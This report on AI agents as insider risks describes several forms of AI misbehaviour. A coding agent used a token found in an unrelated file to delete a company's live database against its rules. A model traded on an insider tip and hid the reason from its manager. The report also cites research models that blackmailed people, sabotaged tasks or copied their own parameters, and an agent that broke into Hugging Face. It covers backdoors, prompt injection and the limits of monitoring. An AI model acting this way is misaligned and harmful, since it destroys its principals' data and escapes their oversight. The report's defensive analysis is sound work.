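# Granting AI Systems Privileged Access: Training Provenance and Behavioural Monitoring

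## Why AI systems with access are treated as an insider risk

Organisations now give AI systems the kind of access they used to reserve for trusted staff. Suppose a government agency wants an AI agent (a language model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools) to maintain its internal servers. The agent would install updates, read system logs, restart failed services and change configurations overnight. This work requires an administrator's credentials, which would also let the agent copy the agency's files, delete the backups or lock out the human administrators.

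The official who decides on the request has two main grounds for approving it. The official can trust the model because a known developer built it from known data, by a process that someone has checked, and nobody has altered it since. Or the official can trust the model only while someone watches what it does, and withdraw the access when its conduct looks wrong. An agency can do both, but each takes money and staff time, and each misses things that the other might catch.

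Privileged access is permission to read, change or control systems and data where misuse could cause serious harm, such as the access the server agent's credentials provide. Insider risk is the risk that someone or something with authorised access uses it harmfully, deliberately or not. Training provenance is the evidence of who made a model, from what data, by what process, and whether anyone altered it afterwards. Behavioural monitoring is continuous observation of what a deployed model does, writes or computes, to detect harmful conduct.

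### What makes an AI system an insider

The idea of the insider comes from personnel security, the branch of security that deals with people an organisation has chosen to trust. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays an organisation's trust through conduct that could cause harm. They add that the definition works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Paul Martin used to run the British government's authority for personnel security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They complain that personnel security specialists mostly do not think about AI, and that AI researchers mostly do not think about insiders.

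"Betrayal" suggests a motive, and whether a language model can have one is disputed. Martin and Mercer themselves doubt it. In their view, current models lack self-awareness, and what looks like calculated deceit usually comes from statistical prediction applied to an ambiguous prompt. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition does not require a motive, since it covers insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces this definition to two elements: the insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security. An agent that wipes a backup because it misread an instruction meets both, just as a careless employee would.

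One of the human cases that Pistillo and colleagues list resembles the server example. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network. He used that access to deny others administrative control over parts of the network.

In a memorandum for the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. They cite research settings in which models have blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own parameters elsewhere and secretly acquired tools that were off limits. They concede that models that behave this way in adversarial experiments will not necessarily do so in ordinary use. The comparison therefore holds for the kinds of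 damage an AI insider could do, but people and models differ a good deal in how often the damage will happen and what would prevent it.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that most American insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel". An agency can therefore run a fully compliant insider-risk programme and have no procedure for an AI agent on its servers.

### The personnel security model and where it stops fitting

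Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into three kinds of measures. Pre-trust measures come before the decision to trust someone and include interviews and checks of identity, criminal records and work history. In-trust measures apply once the person has access and include access controls, automated monitoring, reporting channels and the investigation of leads. Foundations, such as governance, risk management, incident management and a security culture, support the other two.

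Martin and Mercer list the same foundations for human and AI insiders. In-trust measures also carry over with little change, except that decommissioning replaces disciplinary sanctions. An organisation can restrict an AI agent's access, stop data from leaving the network, log what the agent does and follow up anything odd.

The first difficulty is with pre-trust measures. Martin and Mercer say that none of the usual checks on a human applicant maps directly onto an AI system, so they offer analogies. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, corresponds to a CV. Tests of honesty and reasoning correspond to an assessment of the candidate. An examination of the training data corresponds to questions about debts and criminal associates, and the model's reputation among vendors and users corresponds to a criminal record.

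Some of these substitutes are weak. A criminal record is useful because courts and police keep it and the applicant cannot edit it. Nobody keeps an equivalent for AI systems, though Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could. Model cards lack this independence because developers write them about their own products. Psychometric testing is also less informative for AI systems. In people, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour, but a model's answers depend so heavily on its instructions that Martin and Mercer call the idea of an inherent personality "somewhat dubious".

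A more serious difference is that an AI system may change after the organisation has vetted it, whereas an employee remains the same person. A commercial model is one part of a larger system, and the vendor can update any component without telling the user. Martin and Mercer also warn that a system already in service may get less scrutiny at an upgrade than it got before its first deployment, even though new training data can change its outputs. A pre-trust check on the server agent is therefore valid only until the system changes, and the agency may not know when that happens.

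Deterrence also works differently for AI systems. Security staff deter human insiders by making them fear detection and punishment. For AI, Martin and Mercer can only suggest aiming deterrence at outsiders who might try to subvert the system. It is also unclear whether anyone could hold an AI meaningfully accountable, and nobody has agreed who should answer for it in the meantime.

AI systems are easier to test than people, because testers can run a great many questions automatically without fatigue affecting the answers. Martin and Mercer think evaluating a language model might take a day given enough resources, whereas reliably judging a person takes far longer. They also acknowledge that many established practices in their field have only a limited basis in evidence, and they call the evidence on the origins of insider risk "flimsy" for humans and AI alike. The insider-risk model is therefore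 a sensible way to sort measures for AI, but there is little proof that those measures work.

### Continuous vetting of cleared staff

People who want governments to monitor AI systems continuously tend to cite how the United States has changed the vetting of its cleared workforce. That workforce numbers more than four million, according to Government Accountability Office testimony in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*, a summary of a February 2026 congressional hearing. Previously, investigators reviewed people with secret clearances every ten years and those with top secret clearances every five. Someone who fell into debt or committed a crime soon after a review could in principle go years before the next one.

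Continuous vetting replaces that cycle. DCPAS's *Suitability/Fitness* (2024), slides from the Defense Department's civilian personnel service, defines it as regular review of a person's background, at any time, to see whether they still meet the requirements. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs automated record checks. When a check turns something up, the agency either works with the person to resolve it or, in some cases, suspends or revokes their clearance. Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* (2021) reported that by October 2021 DCSA had enrolled the Defense Department's entire cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people.

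The old system of periodic reinvestigations has taken longer to disappear. DCSA (2026) announced its end for cleared contractors only on 19 May 2026. Contractors must instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a recruitment site for cleared workers, notes that this rule does not cover federal civilians, the military or the intelligence agencies. It reports that 74 percent of the whole vetted federal workforce was enrolled in the new system in early 2026. Requests for reinvestigation had already fallen from 7,716 in one quarter to 100 in the same quarter a year later. The new system produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. The supporting computer system was due in 2019, and DCSA now expects to finish it in 2027 or 2028.

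Pistillo and colleagues argue for validating models continuously instead of once at purchase, and they name this reform, known as Trusted Workforce 2.0, as a measure the government should adapt to AI. The reform is a good precedent for the principle, because the government decided that clearing a person once and checking again years later was not enough.

Continuous vetting is a poorer precedent for the method, because it consists largely of searching records about people's lives. The first stage of the 2021 enrolment covered three data sets, which included criminal and financial databases according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site. An AI agent has no such records. The counterpart to behavioural monitoring is a separate practice, the monitoring of user activity on classified networks, which Pistillo and colleagues list alongside continuous vetting. The reform also kept checks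 before access, and the government still takes more than 200 days to grant a top-secret clearance. The precedent therefore does not support skipping the vetting and relying on monitoring alone.

### Three origins of disloyal conduct

An AI system is "disloyal" here if it acts against the organisation that deployed it, whether or not it has anything like a motive. How much either approach can do depends on where the disloyalty comes from. Martin and Mercer classify human insiders partly by whether they turned before joining, after joining or on leaving. They see no real AI counterpart to the employee who turns on leaving. The other two phases apply to AI, but the period before deployment needs to be split, because a fault that somebody put there deliberately is a different problem from one that nobody intended.

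Someone with access to the training process can build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Martin and Mercer give the example of a contractor who embeds one to change the system's goals later. A hostile state might also arrange for an unsuspecting organisation to acquire such a system. A related risk is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. Researchers have deliberately trained covertly malicious models and found that some of the behaviour survived efforts to remove it.

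Training can unintentionally produce a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer or deployer did not intend. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which a model acting as a stock trader received an insider tip. The model traded on the tip, although it had information that the company disapproved of insider trading, and then consistently hid the real reason from its manager. In Martin and Mercer's reading, this behaviour does not require an intent to deceive, because the model's goal was to make money and nothing in its instructions connected the management's disapproval to that goal. Whether or not the model intended to deceive, the behaviour arose without sabotage.

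A sound model can start to misbehave after deployment. An attacker might slip text into its input that tells it to forget its previous instructions and reveal senior managers' salaries. Well-meaning developers can also gradually damage a system by modifying its instructions, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". Exposure to new data can shift behaviour too.

| Origin | Provenance checks | Testing before access | Monitoring during access |
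|---|---|---|---|
| Planted during training | Strong bearing: they cover who could touch the data and the model | Finds it only if a test sets off the hidden behaviour | Can catch the act once the trigger appears |
| Unintended, from training | Little bearing: a complete and honest record can describe a misaligned model | Strong bearing, if the test resembles the job | Can catch the act |
| Induced after deployment | None on hostile input; can reveal a swapped or altered model | Measures resistance to attacks that the testers thought of | Strong bearing |

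Monitoring has some bearing on every row, which is the simplest argument for it. Its weakness is that it detects the act itself, so the server agent may already have deleted the backups by the time an alarm sounds. Monitoring also may not show what caused the act. A log entry for a deleted backup looks much the same whether a saboteur planted the behaviour or a malicious email prompted it, but the agency has to replace the model in the first case and filter what the model reads in the second.

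It would help to know which origin is most common. Among people, most known insiders turned after they joined, and deliberate infiltration is rarer. If AI systems followed the same pattern, monitoring would be a better use of money than provenance, but no comparable count exists for them. Martin and Mercer say that few cases have come to light because nobody was actively looking.

### How much access AI systems already have

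Pistillo and colleagues base their case for urgency on the US Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War. Some of their figures match the official record, but others need correcting.

The Department of War announced in May 2026 that GenAI.mil, the platform through which it has offered commercial AI models to its staff since December 2025, had over 1.3 million users. It counted over 1.6 million after the platform's first six months. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes a senior official, James Mazol, who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them more or less daily. Mazol also said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the administration.

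A day after Harper's report, Graham (2026) published *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That weekly figure is higher than Harper's total for everyone who has ever used the platform, so the two cannot both be current unless the officials were counting different things. Harper's figure is probably out of date, because Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, had already given 1.7 million at the start of the summer.

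The count of AI agents is less certain. The figure in the department's May announcement was "hundreds of thousands", while Stanley's was more than 100,000 custom agents. The two may be based on different definitions of an agent, and the lower figure is safer to use.

The department grades the sensitivity of its cloud systems by "impact level". Pistillo and colleagues write that agents on GenAI.mil may work at Impact Level 5, with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Lopez's official news story, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, confirms that level for the platform's version of Google's Gemini model but does not mention agents. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 holds information classified up to secret. Level 7 is the tier above.

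The memorandum overstates what its source shows about the classified levels. Pistillo and colleagues write that AI models "are now deployed" at Levels 6 and 7, and cite the May announcement. But the department announced agreements with eight companies, which "will provide resources to deploy" their products there. Other reporting does show models in use on classified systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes a migration from one vendor's models to others, which implies that classified work already uses them. GenAI.mil seems to be a different case, since in September Mazol still spoke of the secret and top-secret networks as places where the department was going to put frontier models. Most likely, some classified systems already run such models, but GenAI.mil, with well over a million users, had not yet reached that level.

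An agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. In the same article, Garrett Lee, who sells security products for Broadcom, warns that an AI system's access can amount to more than the files it may open. In his hypothetical case, a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans works out which units will be least ready in the next 60 days. No single document contains that assessment, so no classification marking protects it.

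A DCSA bulletin found that 44 percent of organisations surveyed had little or no view of their AI agents' activity. The figure deserves some caution because it comes by way of FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security vendor, who does not describe the sample. The Pentagon is still reviewing its own rules. On 27 October 2026 Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will examine how vendors obtain authorisation, accounts and network access, and whether one approval could serve several parts of the department.

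## Defining and limiting the access

An organisation needs a written account of what a model will be able to do before it can sensibly vet the model or decide how closely to monitor it. For the server agent, that account must include everything the administrator's credentials give access to, which is far more than the maintenance work requires.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives guidance on this step. The Centre published it jointly with five other government agencies: the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

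The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that strictly followed this advice would refuse the server agent its administrator's credentials. Yet the agencies also observe that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and many of their recommendations concern agents whose mistakes would have serious consequences. An organisation that grants the access anyway can use those recommendations to limit it to what the job requires.

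### Listing what the system can reach

Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, proposes a form for the list in FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. He wants every agent that the government buys to come with an "authority statement". It would name the agent's credentials, network reach, rights to run code, access to data, means of outside communication and the actions it can take without human approval. This is one consultant's idea and not federal policy, but it covers most of what an approving official needs. For the server agent, with rows added for inherited access and irreversible actions, it might look like this:

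| What to list | Entry for the server agent | What an official could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Administrator account on the internal servers | Keys and tokens in any file the agent can read |
| Data stores | System logs and configuration files | Every other file on those servers, including staff documents |
| Network routes | The internal network and the vendors' update sites | Onward routes from the servers to other networks |
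| Tools and code | Software installer and command line | A command line can run programs that nobody listed |
| Outside communication | Alerts to the administrator on call | Web requests that could carry data out |
| Inherited access | Rights of the employee who starts a task | Tokens that connected services hold |
| Irreversible actions | Deleting backups, erasing logs | Deleting an encryption key, which makes the data unreadable |

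The credentials row is harder to fill in than it looks, as PocketOS found on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. In a file unrelated to the job, it found an API token, a string of characters that lets a program use an online service. It used the token to order Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete a storage volume that held the live data.

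Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that Crane's token was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which kind to pick when creating a token.

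The two accounts are closer than they appear. Abdelwahab's narrower tokens restrict which projects a program can touch but, as he describes them, don't limit it to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. He does mention a separate route for third-party apps with finer permissions. A narrower token would have protected the live data only if it had excluded the live environment. Under either account, nobody at PocketOS had an accurate record of what the token allowed. The inventory therefore has to record what each credential permits, whatever its intended purpose, and someone has to search the agent's working files for credentials that nobody meant to give it.

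An agent that inherits an employee's access rights can open everything that employee can, most of which the task does not need. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles", according to MeriTalk (2026). A person with few rights can also act through an agent that has more, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

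Access can also leak through a connected service. Drift, an AI sales assistant from Salesloft, held tokens that gave it access to its customers' accounts on Salesforce, a platform for sales and customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report for Google, describes how an attacker used stolen copies of those tokens in August 2025 to export large volumes of data. No AI system misbehaved in this incident; the customers had given Drift standing access to their records, and anyone who held the tokens had the same access.

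Salesloft's investigation, quoted in Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, found that the attacker carried out reconnaissance in the company's systems between March and June 2025. The attacker had got into Salesloft's code repositories, and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. A Google analyst estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

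At first Salesloft indicated that only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce were at risk. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attacker had also compromised tokens for Drift's email connection, and told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the product as potentially compromised. A customer with an up-to-date inventory of Drift's connections could have started replacing tokens that day instead of first having to work out what Drift was connected to.

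The stolen records contained further credentials, and the attacker searched them for passwords and keys to cloud services. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched its own compromised data and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity linked to them. Anyone who can read a database of customer support cases can also use any passwords that customers have pasted into it to reach other systems, so the database may be more sensitive than it looks in an inventory.

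### Building the grant

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want each agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also want organisations to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents running, and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. If three agents share one account, the log cannot show which of them deleted a file, and staff cannot cut off one without stopping the other two.

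Least privilege then limits each identity to the access its present task requires. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has permission to write anywhere in the file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The employee is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. An agent that could write only to the folders that patches change would have installed the patch but been unable to delete the logs. The agencies also recommend dividing work between agents, so that one reads and another acts, and preventing any agent from changing its own privileges.

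Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A backup program does the same few things every night, so an administrator can list them, but people use agents partly to handle problems that nobody listed in advance. The agencies recommend starting with narrow access and widening it in phases, with the agent set to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This takes staff time, and useful work may be delayed each time the agent stops.

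Denying an agent access also works only if it has no other way in. The PocketOS agent got past an obstacle by using a credential it had found. Tsipursky cites a larger case from July 2026, in which an agent under evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Over several days, the agent took roughly 17,600 actions, many of which failed. It stole credentials and rebuilt its routes as defenders cut them off. Removing stray credentials and isolating the agent's network therefore matter as much as keeping its list of permissions short.

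Credentials should also expire. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. The PocketOS token was long-lived and stored in a file on a developer's machine. If it had expired after the domain work, the agent could not have used it. Expiry protects much less against an agent that can request a new credential for each task. It can also fail against a thief who has stolen a refresh token, which lets the holder obtain new access tokens. Drift had both access and refresh tokens, and Salesloft had to revoke both.

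Some actions should wait for a person's approval. The agencies' examples are system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. They would also quarantine any request to delete logs until someone has reviewed it. The designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

Written instructions to the agent are a poor substitute for such a control. PocketOS had put safety rules in its project settings, and Cursor's instructions to the model prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. Its answer is not a reliable record of what caused the deletion, but Crane confirms that the rules it cited were consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own. He concludes that the systems that receive the agent's commands have to enforce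 the rules. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, which sells security products, made the same point at the October conference: "You can't expect the model to protect itself." IDMWORKS, a vendor of identity services, reports that in January 2025 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), new attacks on AI agents succeeded 81 percent of the time. The models tested are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

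The agent must also be unable to supply the approval itself. Crane suggests that a provider could make the user type the volume's name, or could ask for approval by text message or email. A language model can type the volume's name, so a text message or email is the better choice, provided the agent cannot read or answer it.

Finally, staff must be able to take the access back by removing the agent from the registry, cancelling its live credentials, stopping any sub-agents it has started and revoking the tokens that connected services hold for it. The agent must have no access to these controls, because an agent with full administrator's rights could lock staff out, as Terry Childs did in San Francisco. When to use them depends on alarm thresholds, which are a separate problem.

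### One request under zero trust

Zero trust is a security design that checks each request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners apply it to agents by requiring a central "policy decision point", a service that decides whether to allow each request. Suppose that at two in the morning a disk on the mail server is nearly full, and the server agent requests the deletion of last week's backup. With the agencies' controls in place, the request could go as follows:

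1. The agent sends the request to a gateway in front of the backup system and proves its identity with its own key. The gateway checks the key against the registry. The agent's software also supplies cryptographic evidence that it is running the expected, unmodified code.
2. The gateway asks the policy service for a decision. It passes on the agent's identity, the action, the target, the task and the employee on whose behalf the agent is working.
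3. The policy service applies the organisation's rules. It would allow a restart of the mail program at once, but the rules require approval for deleting a backup. It holds the request and alerts the administrator on call.
4. If the administrator approves, the service issues a credential for that one backup, valid for a few minutes, and the gateway lets the deletion through. If the administrator refuses or does not answer, the gateway blocks it.
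5. The gateway records the request, the decision and the result in a log that the agent cannot alter. The credential expires, and the agent's next request starts again at the first step.

Another hypothetical case from the agencies shows the risk of not checking every request. A company gives a customer support agent broad access when the agent starts up, and its systems store that decision. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent and uses the stored permission to reach account functions. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check would have given the company a chance to refuse the initial request for account functions.

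Zero trust checks which agent is making a request and whether the rules permit it, but cannot verify why the agent is making it. If a saboteur planted a backdoor in the model during training, the agent would still present a valid key and its code would match the approved version. The evidence in the first step shows only that nobody has changed the software since the organisation approved it. Assessing whether the model was sound at that point requires training provenance and testing.

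The rules also have to be specific enough to catch harmful actions. Railway's systems correctly authenticated the PocketOS deletion and then, as Abdelwahab explains, carried it out as they would have for any automated script with the same token. An identity check alone would not have stopped the deletion, but a rule that compared the action with the task would have, because a job in the test environment gives no reason to delete live data.

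### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

NIST has begun working out how to build such a system from existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre that would build example systems with commercial products and publish a practice guide. The draft came out on 5 February and was open for comment until 2 April.

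Most of the standards under consideration predate AI agents. OAuth issues tokens that grant limited access, and OpenID Connect handles authentication. SPIFFE gives cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM creates, updates and removes identities across systems. Next Generation Access Control expresses detailed rules about who may do what and can update them in response to events. The Model Context Protocol, a newer standard that connects models to tools and data, already relies on OAuth for authorisation.

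The draft is most informative about the questions NIST has not settled. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict the actions an agent will need. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of what an agent produces by combining sources, as with the hypothetical military readiness assessment that no single document contained. Finally, they ask how to tie an agent's action to the human who approved it, and how to keep tamper-proof logs. Handling the server agent's deletion request depends on workable answers to nearly all of these questions.

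The first phase would cover only agents inside an enterprise, not external agents from untrusted sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew over 600 formal responses. A conference programme lists a talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the draft, on the feedback and NIST's next steps for 10 November 2026. IDMWORKS reports that another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. Its aims include research on how to authenticate agents. For now, an official who has to approve an agent can consult a long list of recommended controls, but NIST's proposed practice guide is still being planned.

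### Levels of authority and human approval

Tsipursky divides AI systems into three levels by what they can reach and change, and asks for stricter controls at each. The server agent could operate at any of the three:

| Level | What the server agent would do | Controls that Tsipursky proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Read approved logs and suggest repairs for a person to carry out | Ordinary checks on data, privacy and accuracy, with human review |
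| Reversible actions in a confined environment | Install updates on test servers that staff can restore | Short-lived credentials, least privilege, full logs, approval before reaching more important systems |
| Consequential actions | Change live servers, alter important records, send data outside | Independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, fast revocation, rehearsed incident response |

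The scheme is useful because it lets an agency adopt advisory systems widely without first solving the problems of the top level. Its weakness is that an agent's level depends on the most harmful action it can take, which may have little to do with its assigned task. The PocketOS agent was assigned a second-level task in a test environment, but the token in the unrelated file made it a third-level agent without anyone's approval.

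The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners grade individual actions by their stakes instead of grading whole systems. For moderate stakes, they suggest that several agents approve an action together, and for high stakes they add human approval. Approval by several agents is weaker if they all run on the same model, since they could share a fault or backdoor.

Officials disagree about how much to rely on human approval. At the October conference, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop". Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step because of cutbacks and limited contract support. MeriTalk reports that he would rather have the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring to limit the risk.

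In an invented but plausible example, the server agent makes 2,000 requests a night and a person spends 30 seconds on each, so approval takes nearly 17 hours of work. Few agencies could pay for that, and a reviewer approving the thousandth restart of the night will probably not look closely. If the rules require a person to approve only one request in a hundred, the work falls to ten minutes. Rojas is right that constant approval will not scale, but the monitoring he proposes instead can replace it only where someone can still limit the damage after it has begun.

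### How much harm monitoring can prevent

For harm that builds up gradually, a simple formula gives the loss:

loss = rate of harm × time until someone cuts the access

Suppose the server agent starts copying personnel records to an outside address at 5,000 an hour. If staff need three hours to notice, decide and revoke the access, the agency loses 15,000 records. If the gateway limits the agent to 500 records an hour, the agency loses 1,500 in the same time. Without the limit, staff would have to revoke the access within 18 minutes to keep the loss that low. The limit is usually easier to arrange than faster monitoring, and it works before anyone notices a problem.

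The formula can also set the cap. An agency that could tolerate the loss of 1,000 records, and needs three hours to respond, should allow no more than about 333 an hour. Legitimate work above that rate then has to wait or get special permission. A cap can also make theft harder to spot, because a slow leak looks more like normal use. If the agent leaks 500 records an hour and nobody notices for 30 hours, the loss is back to 15,000.

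In the Drift case the delay was far longer. The theft began as early as 8 August 2025, according to Larsen and colleagues, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, so the attacker may have had about 12 days. In that time, even an agent capped at 500 records an hour could leak 144,000. The real attacker also worked at an uneven rate. One of the queries that Larsen and colleagues published requested up to 10,000 support cases at once, so a customer might have lost much of its data before anyone could react. The attacker later deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived, and customers could search them for evidence of what was taken.

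Counting records also understates the loss when credentials are stolen. A stolen password can do harm until its owner changes it, which may be long after the agency has cut off the thief's access. For Cloudflare, the 104 tokens probably mattered more than thousands of ordinary support messages.

Detecting a single irreversible act after it happens cannot prevent or reverse the harm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane, and he had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. An alarm in the first minute would not have saved the data. Only a safeguard already in place, such as a narrower token, a required approval or a delay built into the command, could have prevented the deletion.

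Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, according to a message from Crane reported by Tom's Hardware. When Crane wrote his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and he had restored a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups. PocketOS had not planned on this recovery, and it came too late for the rental firms. Their customers arrived to collect vehicles on the Saturday morning, and the firms had no record of who they were.

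Railway has since changed the command so that a deletion through its API takes effect only after 48 hours, as deletions through its website already did. This makes monitoring useful, because a customer who notices the deletion in that time can cancel it and restore the data. The delay has to be longer than the organisation realistically takes to respond, including on weekends and holidays, and the service may still be down until someone acts.

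A disclosed secret cannot be taken back, nor can an email that has reached its recipient. Copying records is also irreversible, so monitoring can protect only the records not yet copied. For the server agent, the agency can cap and monitor outgoing data and keep earlier versions of each configuration so that staff can restore them. It should either deny the agent permission to delete the last copy of a backup or require a person's approval every time.

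## Vetting the developer

Once the official knows what the server agent could reach, the next step is to vet the company that made the model. Governments have long experience of this, and an investigator can examine the company's owners, offices, employees and legal history. But the official wants to know how the model will behave, and evidence about a company supports only some conclusions about its products.

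### What an organisation can check

| What to check | What a good result supports | Where the inference breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and legal jurisdiction | No hostile owner or government can order the company to alter the model or hand over customers' data | A company with friendly owners can still produce a misaligned model |
| Security of training systems | Outsiders had little chance to tamper with the data or the model | Staff have legitimate access, and much training data comes from outside |
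| Staff vetting | People with known criminal or foreign intelligence ties are less likely to work on the model | Vetting may not cover contractors and data suppliers, and honest staff make mistakes |
| Incident record | The company finds faults, reports them and repairs them | A company that never looks for incidents has a clean record |
| Outside audits | Someone other than the developer has checked its controls | An audit covers certain controls on a certain date, and often leaves out the model's behaviour |
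| Contractual duties | The buyer will hear about changes and has a remedy if the company breaks its word | The remedy comes after the harm, and a contract binds the company, not the model |

Like other evidence of provenance, these checks help more against deliberate sabotage than against accidental misalignment.

The buyer should ask how many people can alter the training data or the finished model, who has to approve each change, and whether a log records it. These details are more useful than general assurances about staff, because a developer might vet every employee and still let hundreds of engineers change the training data without a second person's approval.

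Incident records are easy to misread because a company that investigates break-ins by its own agents and publishes the results will look worse than a competitor that does neither. Asking how the company discovered each incident and how quickly it told its customers is more informative. Salesloft, for example, at first underestimated how many Drift customers were at risk.

The contract is the one item the agency can shape. It could require notice before any update, continued access to the old version while the agency tests the new one, prompt reports of security incidents, and the name of any other company's model that the product is built on. A clause forbidding hidden behaviour is weaker, since it mainly lets the agency sue after the harm is done.

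Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had passed unusually thorough checks. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. DCSA, the agency that vets cleared staff, spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified work. In June 2025 the government also authorised Claude for work up to Impact Level 5 under FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services. The clearance is evidence about the company and the authorisation is evidence about the security of the service, but neither can establish what a model learned in training.

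### Exclusion by country

The simplest form of vetting is to reject a developer because of where it is based. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became the main example after its R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Texas banned its app from state government devices the next day. On 4 February Australia's Department of Home Affairs told federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The minister, Tony Burke, said the reason was the risk to national security, not the app's Chinese origin.

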